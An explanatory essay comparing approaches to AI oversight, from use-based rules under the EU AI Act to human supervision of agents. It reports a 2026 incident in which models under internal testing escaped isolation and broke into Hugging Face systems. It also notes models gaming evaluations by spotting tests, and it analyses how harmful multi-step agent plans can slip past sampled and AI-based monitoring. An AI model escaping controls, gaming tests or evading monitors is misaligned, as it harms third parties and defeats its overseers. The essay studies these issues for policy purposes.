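# Competing Approaches to AI Oversight and How Each Can Fail

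## What an approach to AI oversight assumes

AI oversight means the laws, institutions and technical checks people use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and "rogue" AI systems, and the press calls all of them AI legislation.

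An approach to AI oversight includes both a method and the beliefs about AI that the method depends on. Someone who sees AI as a tool will want rules for the people who use it. Someone who sees it as a product will emphasize testing by the maker and a right to sue when the product fails. Others may see AI as the activity of a few companies, whose management needs supervising, or as a strategic asset to keep from rivals. And if an AI system acts on its own, somebody has to monitor what the system does. The essay *Governing Hyperobjects* goes further and claims that the usual economic case for regulation, correcting market failures, fits AI badly because AI is not a conventional economic or legal object. Whether or not that is right, rules based on a mistaken belief about what AI is may do little.

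### From training data to AI agent

An AI model is a trained network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It divides development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

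The developer, meaning the company that trains the AI model, first collects and cleans a huge amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly each time the model makes a mistake. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The model's abilities come out of the data rather than being written by hand, so the developer has to test the model to learn what it can do.

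In post-training, the developer refines this raw model, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer alternates rounds of training with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Much of AI oversight relies on these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests have become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

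An AI model needs other software before people can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers also add filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and act. Scaffolding turns a model into an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without approval of each step. Claude Code, for example, is an agent that writes software with little human supervision.

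Internal use means running an AI model inside the developer's own company, before or without public release. Outsiders see little of this stage, though several of the agent incidents of 2026 began there. When a developer does release a model, it can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone can run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. The deployer is whoever puts the model to use, often a different company. For example, a shop may run its customer service on a chatbot powered by another firm's model. The developer continues to monitor and update the model, so the version in use after some months may differ from the one that passed the tests.

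Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in AI abilities have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A rule based only on pre-training therefore covers less of what makes a system capable than it would have a few years ago.

Oversight can apply at almost any stage of this path. Export controls act before training begins, by limiting who can buy chips. Pre-release approval comes after the evaluations and before the public gets access. Rules about particular uses, and requirements that a person supervise the system, apply once a deployer starts using it. Liability follows after someone has been harmed, and under strict liability the defendant must pay even if it was not careless. A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a developer's AI models or practices, can cover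 any stage that the developer opens to inspection. Entity-based regulation applies to a kind of company rather than to a particular AI model or use, so it can cover every stage, including a developer's internal use of its models.

The choice of when to begin oversight depends on an assumption. Starting late assumes that nothing very bad happens earlier, while starting early requires somebody to recognise danger before anyone has used the system.

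### Five questions to ask of any approach

The beliefs are easier to find with a fixed set of questions:

1. What does the approach oversee: a use, an AI model, a company, an agent or the chips?
2. When does it act?
3. Who does the overseeing?
4. What information do the overseers have?
5. What power do they have to act on it?

Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven groups of actors that could be overseen: chip designers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, supporting platforms and end users. They note that one company can belong to several groups (Google belongs to at least four). Rules are less precise the closer they are to the chips, because the same chip can be used for climate research or weapons design. Rules closer to the user can be more precise, but they require someone to monitor how AI is used, which is hard at scale. Chip rules also assume that computing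 power is a fair proxy for dangerous capability. If developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power, the rules will miss systems they were meant to cover.

Oversight can aim to prevent harm or respond after it occurs. The case for prevention is stronger when harm is irreversible or happens so fast that a remedy would come too late. But prevention requires prediction, which is difficult for a technology with so many applications. Waiting lets society learn from what goes wrong, but people are harmed in the process.

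The remaining questions tend to be related. An agency needs legal authority, expertise and a budget, and even then it can observe some things far more easily than others. Officials can check whether a shipment of chips crossed a border, but they depend on audits, investigations and whistleblowers to learn whether a company's internal safety practice matches its public promises. As for power, Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Severity may still matter when penalties are small. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets the state's attorney general sue developers for up to $1,000,000 when they fail to report safety incidents or to follow their own safety frameworks, which is less than one per cent of a development cost in the hundreds of millions.

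### When the oversight works and the danger remains

Any answer to these questions may rest on a false assumption. Assumption failure occurs when oversight runs as designed but fails to achieve its aim because it assumes something false about AI. It is easy to confuse with more familiar problems, which need different remedies.

The LessWrong post *exploring known unknowns in the ai regulatory landscape* summarises a scheme by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese for judging regulation by its activities (the rules that officials adopt and the resources they commit), by the behaviour of the regulated companies, and by outcomes, meaning changes in the underlying problem. This scheme helps distinguish weak enforcement, where officials adopt a rule and companies ignore it, from assumption failure, where companies comply and the problem persists anyway.

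Industry capture and lack of political will mostly cause harm at the level of activities. Capture happens when companies bend a rule or its application to their own advantage. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation* warned of this when the heads of leading AI companies were asking Congress to introduce licensing, because licences can protect the firms that already hold them from competition. Political will is lacking when legislators never pass the rule, or pass it but decline to fund the staff it needs.

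The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows the difference. Congress passed it to settle a long dispute between record companies and equipment makers over whether people could lawfully copy music at home. The Act permitted home copying and added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Its drafters believed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be common in homes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts that they described the regulated devices in painstaking detail and left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. The tape recorder never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied music from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", which was obsolete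 less than six years after it passed.

More inspectors would have changed nothing, because the maker of the Rio was obeying the law. The problem would have been weak enforcement if manufacturers had sold tape recorders without paying the royalty and officials had ignored it, capture if manufacturers had persuaded officials to set the royalty near zero, and a lack of political will if Congress had let the dispute continue. If a danger would remain even with full compliance and an honest, well-funded agency, at least one of the approach's assumptions is wrong.

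The causes can mix. A company has an incentive to encourage a false belief that leaves its conduct outside the rules, and lawmakers may adopt the belief because it is convenient. The test shows what would have to change, but not who is to blame.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy, such as "vehicle" in a ban on vehicles in a park, and the proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. Many assumption failures in law will look like this, but the two problems are distinct. Careless drafting can misspecify a rule without any mistaken belief about technology, and a false belief can make an approach fail without any proxy in a statute. For example, a company that trusts an employee to catch an AI agent's errors has written no legal rule, but the employee may still be too slow.

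A wrong assumption can leave a danger uncovered, as it did when the recording law failed to cover the Rio, or it can burden harmless activity. Nevada made the second mistake in 2011, when it passed the first American law on driverless cars. The law defined an autonomous vehicle broadly enough to include any car with automatic collision avoidance, which was already common in new models, and the legislature had to repeal it and write another.

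Some rules make both errors at once. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then anyone could link ordinary machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The controls still cost American exporters sales but no longer kept much computing power from anyone.

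An imprecise rule can still work. A speed limit of 55 catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Lawmakers know roughly how it errs and accept those errors. When a rule rests on a false assumption, the people who wrote it don't know how it errs, and they are more likely to discover one kind of error than the other. An accident may reveal a danger the rule failed to cover, but there is no such event to investigate when a needless rule keeps a useful product from being built.

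### How CSET takes proposals apart

It would help to have a proposal's assumptions written down before it becomes law. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tries to do this. It sets out each proposal's answers to four questions (why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how) and examines how those answers fit together. For example, a proposal that gives auditors the job of checking AI models assumes that capable auditors exist and can get access.

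They applied the method to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk; *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by three civil society groups; a paper on frontier regulation by 24 scholars; California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed; and a short framework by four US senators. An assumption counts as shared if at least two proposals contain it. Some of their results:

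| Assumption | Proposals that contain it |
|---|---|
| Companies' disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 of 5 |
| Safety and risk management standards are necessary | 5 of 5 |
| Government has the talent for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 of 5 |
| Outside auditors exist and have the capacity and access to do the work | 4 of 5 |
| Identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm is effective | 4 of 5 |
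| Developers can shut an AI model down completely | 1 of 5 (SB-1047) |
| The best stage for managing risk is deployment | 1 of 5 (OpenAI) |

There was much less agreement on which techniques work. Three proposals include preventing the theft of AI models. The other two omit it, perhaps because their writers thought it unimportant, or important but years from a solution. Narayanan and colleagues think the exercise is valuable in cases like this because it turns a vague disagreement into a question someone could investigate. Shared assumptions also show where to spend money before it is clear which proposal will prevail. Better auditors, for example, would help four of the five.

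The method cannot settle whether an assumption is true. Four proposals rely on outside auditors, yet Narayanan and colleagues cite research finding that auditors lack independence and work to poorly scoped standards. If the auditors are inadequate, all four proposals fail together, so their agreement is not reassuring. The sample is also small and American, and a proposal that does not mention a point does not necessarily reject it. Narayanan and colleagues do not rank the proposals, as that was not their purpose.

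These assumptions can be sorted into four kinds, which helps distinguish assumption failure from similar failures. Factual assumptions concern the state of the world, and mechanism assumptions concern whether a technique works. When either kind is false about AI, the result is assumption failure. Capacity assumptions concern the skills and resources of the people in charge, so a false one usually produces weak enforcement. Normative assumptions concern values, such as whether government or industry should have the main responsibility. Evidence can inform disputes over these but not settle them.

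CSET left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which their measures should come. This gap matters because much depends on the stage at which oversight begins. Comparing proposals also fails to expose widely shared assumptions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) challenges one of these, that making AI development safer necessarily means slowing it down, and argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully hindering innovation. The CSET analysis relies on the same assumption when it says that licensing works only if it balances reducing risk with promoting innovation. Whether the trade-off is as general as people assume depends on how well the policies Winter and Bullock have in mind work in practice, which a comparison of proposals cannot show.

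## Regulating the uses of AI

Use-based regulation treats AI as a general tool, like electricity or a spreadsheet, whose danger lies in what people do with it. A bank that lets an AI model decide who gets a loan may discriminate unlawfully, while the same model can summarise the bank's staff meetings with little risk. Supporters therefore want rules for using AI in fields such as lending, hiring or medicine, and would leave the model itself mostly alone. The agency that already supervises the field usually oversees its use of AI. It acts once a system is in use and gets most of its information from the deployer.

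Regulating the uses of AI assumes that harms are specific to a use, so an official who knows the use knows most of what matters. It also assumes that an identifiable deployer controls the use, since otherwise nobody can be held to the rule. Finally, it assumes that existing law mostly suffices, because discrimination, fraud and malpractice are illegal whether or not a computer is involved, and that lawmakers only have to fill some gaps. The United Kingdom has largely relied on these assumptions. The European Union was less confident about existing law and wrote a new law, the AI Act of 2024.

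### The EU's risk tiers

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. A company first checks its system against the practices prohibited in Article 5, which include social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

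If the system is not on that list, the company checks whether it is high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that an outside body must check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The employment category, for example, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

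A system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. The provider, which is the Act's word for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exception applies but must register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* records that negotiators restored it in May 2026. Companies are still waiting for final guidance on which systems are exempt, as the Commission's guidelines on classification were only a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

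Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its risks, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can supervise it (Article 14). The provider must then show that the system meets these requirements, and for most Annex III uses it may do that assessment itself. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. An employer must also tell its workers before using such a system on them.

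The Act places lighter duties on companies whose systems could mislead people. Companies that offer chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is a machine, and those that offer image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. Companies have almost no duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

### General-purpose models and the 2026 timetable

These tiers work only if a system has a purpose to classify. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it tied the high-risk duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions and sales material. That suits a program built to sort CVs, but a large language model can sort CVs, write poems and write computer code without its developer intending any of these uses in particular. The draft had no separate duties for such models. Whoever turned one into a hiring tool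 would have had to meet the high-risk duties, often without access to the training data or the developer's tests.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while EU legislators were still working on the AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, included general-purpose AI in its version that December, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Their providers generally have to document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the provider must also run evaluations, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties apply regardless of how the model is used, so the Act in effect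 regulates models as well as uses.

The two parts now run on different schedules. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The Annex III duties were due to begin six days later, and the Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

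| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, the prohibitions and the general-purpose rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for certain older systems to mark synthetic content |
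| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

As of October 2026, the EU can enforce the rules that legislators added because regulating uses was not enough, but the duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems do not yet apply.

The Omnibus also gave existing law a larger role. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where a sector law already contains similar AI requirements, and the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, also gained a bigger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

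### The case for regulating uses

IBM has promoted what it calls "precision regulation" since 2020. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, presented the idea to the US Senate in 2023, arguing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people is greatest. A chatbot that recommends restaurants does not need the same rules as a system that helps decide who gets credit. IBM sells AI to other businesses, so it has an interest in light rules for the technology. Focusing on the riskier uses still makes sense, because inspectors who have to check every restaurant chatbot have less time for credit systems.

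Another reason to regulate the uses of AI is that existing regulators know their own fields. The UK asks them to apply common principles to AI, on the view that a medical regulator understands a wrong diagnosis better than a general AI agency would. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, supports this arrangement but describes large gaps. Educational technology has no regulator, and misinformation spans many sectors. When the paper came out, the government had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI capabilities, compared with £400 million until the end of the decade for its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The paper recommends more money and powers for the regulators and a separate, narrow law for frontier AI.

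The fullest defence of regulating uses comes from Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan of the CSET study) and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption takes decades. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. In their view, the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so slow adoption gives regulators time.

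Their evidence is strongest for fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation the tool was partly copying a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Pre-release testing missed this fault, which was found only after hospitals began using the tool.

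Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary regulation can discipline companies. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and fell behind partly because regulators revoked its licence. They admit that regulation has worked less well for social media. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, whereas researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people, and regulators have been slow to act. Existing law therefore seems to be enough mainly where someone can trace the harm to its cause.

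### A biased hiring system

Regulating the uses of AI should work well in hiring. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors, because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed when she submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and got an interview only with the later one. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The EEOC didn't need an AI law because age discrimination in hiring has been illegal in the United States since 1967. The harm also came from one use of the software, and the EEOC could identify the employer to sue.

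It was an easy case, though, because the software contained an explicit age limit and the applicant found it with a lucky experiment. A model that has learned to prefer certain postcodes contains no such rule, and most rejected applicants see only the rejection. The EU's high-risk duties are meant for this situation. They require the provider to look for bias in its data and the deployer to keep logs that an investigator can read. The Omnibus makes the search for bias easier by letting companies process sensitive personal data for bias detection in more cases. The argument continues in the United States, where members debated at a House committee hearing in February 2026 whether to add transparency and anti-bias requirements or rely on existing statutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Weigh Government's Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers* (2026).

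Rules for hiring can also cover far too much. In 2025, Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Small businesses were exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out how broadly the bill defined a decision. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer who asked a chatbot to help draft the job description might have needed one too.

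Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to calling whole fields, such as hiring or insurance, "high-risk". Risk may vary more between tasks within a field than average risk varies between fields. Software that rejects applicants belongs in a different class from software that turns a scanned CV into text, even if the same personnel department uses both. The EU's exception for narrow procedural tasks partly answers this objection, but it relies on providers to judge whether their own systems qualify.

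### One AI model with thousands of uses

Regulating uses is harder when the model is general-purpose. Legislators have to identify the main risks of each use in advance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they can, because most legislators are generalists and some of the uses do not exist yet.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. HB 1709 would have required deployers to answer technical questions about their systems that even expert researchers might struggle with. Shifting the duty to the developer does not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer cannot manage the risks of deployments it cannot foresee. The EU requires developers to pass information to the companies building on their models, which should help those companies understand the models but does not give them the power to repair them.

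A fault in a widely used model can affect many sectors at once. If a hospital, a bank and a school all build on the same vulnerable model, each may notice a small problem and report it to a different regulator, or to none. The Tony Blair Institute wants the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to share what it learns about particular models with sector regulators. This would help, but the information would come from a body that examines models rather than their uses.

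Rules for models would not necessarily work better against deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal uses AI to write a persuasive email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The model has no information about whether the email is part of a fraud or a sales campaign. A model that refused both would be useless to honest marketers, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters and browser security. The example supports the premise that harm depends on how AI is used. Regulating uses goes wrong in assuming that one deployer both controls the use and understands the system.

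### Harm during testing, with no deployer

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, several of the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally and that no bank, hospital or employer had deployed.

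A use-based rule does not cover this case. Annex III of the EU Act does not list the testing of AI models, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The chapter on general-purpose models covers models that a provider places on the EU market, so it may apply to part of the incident, because OpenAI had already released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Laws against hacking also apply to AI companies, but they mostly target people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI describes the models as acting against the goals of their assigned tasks.

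Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned of this gap a year earlier. They argued that some of the most worrying properties of frontier models, such as a tendency to deceive, would emerge in training, when there are no users. Even after release, users would have little ability to detect these properties, and it makes little sense to regulate users to stop a model from blackmailing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan did acknowledge that a use-based rule could cover some internal use, such as a developer running its own model to trade on financial markets.

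The incident is also a problem for the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasoned that an AI system would have to perform well in unimportant settings before anyone trusted it in important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early and its makers would redesign it. The models did misbehave at an early stage, but they still caused harm. Intruders would have got into Hugging Face even if every deployer had obeyed every use-based rule, so the failure came from the approach's assumptions rather than from weak enforcement.

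### How defenders reply

Some commentators think people are learning the wrong lesson from July. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that self-serving hype about AI gone rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. That reading makes the event less mysterious, but it does not obviously favour regulating uses, because the remedies in Perrow's examples, such as nuclear plants, concern whoever runs the system.

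The more general reply, which Kapoor and Narayanan develop in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is that regulating a technology for harms it has not caused has serious drawbacks. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for its own agencies and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

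Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than restrict AI models. When computer worms spread across the internet, society responded with better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported vulnerabilities, and did not restrict access to computers. They would extend that kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. They argue that restrictions on models would cause only a short delay anyway, because publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. In the July case, better security at Hugging Face would have been useful whether the intruder was an AI agent or a human.

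Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their case. Slow adoption is evidence about AI's effect on jobs but not about attacks, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They expect a rough transition and blame the US government for failing to fund the resilience they recommend. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three co-authors wrote in May 2026 of "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. A reviewer on Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, adds that the normal-technology argument does not count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

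How much time regulators have depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that will make estimates based on today's limits worthless. An August 2026 post on Kapoor and Narayanan's site, listed in *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are limited evidence, and the AI Futures Project's prediction could still prove right even if agents cannot do such research now.

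The objection that harm is unproven is weaker after what happened in July, however. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. A statute requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests properly would respond to harm that has already happened and bind the companies that run the tests, and a legislature could pass it through the normal process. By their criteria, such a rule is hardly extraordinary, but it would regulate development rather than use.

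## Human supervision of AI systems

Lawmakers who distrust a machine's judgement often require a person to supervise it, assuming that the person will notice when the system goes wrong in time to act. Whether that is true depends on the kind of supervision, because lawmakers and companies use the word for three different jobs.

One job is approving each action, as when a coding agent proposes a command and waits for a yes or no. Another is watching and intervening, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car, who lets the system act but can take over. The third is being able to shut the system down, which may not involve watching it at all until somebody raises an alarm. Each job makes its own demands on the person:

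| | Approving each action | Watching and intervening | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to judge every action before it happens | Enough to react between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Enough to stop the system before damage spreads |
| Information | What the action would do, and why the system proposes it | A live view in which odd behaviour stands out | A reliable alarm, and a record of where the system is running |
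| Competence | Judging a single action | Recognising an abnormal pattern after hours of normal ones | Judging whether stopping would do more harm than continuing |
| Authority | To refuse, without a penalty for the delay | To interrupt work in progress | To halt a service that customers depend on |
| Means | A system that really waits | Controls that work in the middle of a task | A switch that works on every running copy |

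Human supervision of an AI system is only nominal if the supervisor lacks the time to review its decisions, the authority to overrule them, or access to the reasons behind them. A benefits clerk who signs off an algorithm's decisions without seeing the reasons may have enough time and authority, but has no way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU AI Act draws on all three kinds. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures suited to each system's risks, autonomy and setting. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from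 their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and migration. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Article also covers automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Providers have to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of this tendency, which is a modest demand, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no test of whether supervisors catch errors. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and a deployer could then give the supervisor 400 cases a day. Once the postponed duties begin to apply, regulators and courts will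 have to settle whether that counts as "effective" oversight.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people behave and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green also objects that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person in charge. The paper reviews policies and earlier studies, so it does not provide an error rate of its own.

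*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a small but clear loss.

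Across the whole set of experiments, people using AI tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, while people using the AI scored 69 per cent. It seems that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. The pattern is a problem for human supervision because organisations are keenest to use AI where it outperforms their staff.

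Training people to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half saw language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half saw advice without those errors. The first group scored about 73 per cent and the second about 85 per cent. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but the doctors had learned about AI's faults, which makes them roughly the kind of supervisor that Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes.

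The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-generated suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer who makes rejecting a suggestion more work than approving it can therefore expect reviewers to approve more errors.

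All of these studies concern decision aids, which give advice on one case at a time and leave the decision to a person, rather than agents. Some of the findings should also apply to agents, because they are about the supervisor rather than the software. People will probably still defer to a system that is usually right, struggle to check work they couldn't do themselves, and take the easier option. Agents may make each of these problems worse, because the steps of a harmful plan can look harmless one at a time, and the person may see only the agent's summary of what it did.

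The effect sizes do not carry over to supervising agents, because Vaccaro and colleagues measured average performance, whereas supervising an agent is often meant to prevent a rare disaster. A supervisor who makes the average result slightly worse could still be worth having if she stops one ruinous action a year, but none of these experiments was designed to test this.

Evidence on agents is more limited and mostly observational. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined usage records of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. This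 change could reflect a sensible division of effort or growing complacency, and we can't tell which from the records because they don't show which errors people missed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the more favourable interpretation.

### A thousand agents and five hundred reviewers

Human review takes time, even if reviewers make no mistakes. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each took 60 actions an hour, it would have 60,000 actions to review every hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 500 reviewers working without a break. Each reviewer would cover only two agents, and much of the labour the agents were supposed to save would go into watching them.

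The company could check a sample instead. Five reviewers can look at 600 actions an hour, or 1 per cent of the total. But if a harmful plan takes five steps, a random check of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them, and a reviewer who sees one step may not recognise the plan.

The company could instead have another AI system read all 60,000 actions and send the suspicious ones to people. Developers increasingly rely on this kind of monitoring, and it is the only one of these options that keeps up with the agents. But most of its warnings can be false alarms. Suppose that six of the 60,000 actions are dangerous, and that the monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about 605 actions an hour, which is again work for about five reviewers, and they will see more than a hundred false alarms for every dangerous action.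 Those conditions strongly encourage reviewers to dismiss the monitor's warnings, which is the reverse of automation bias. The monitor will also miss a dangerous action about every hour and forty minutes.

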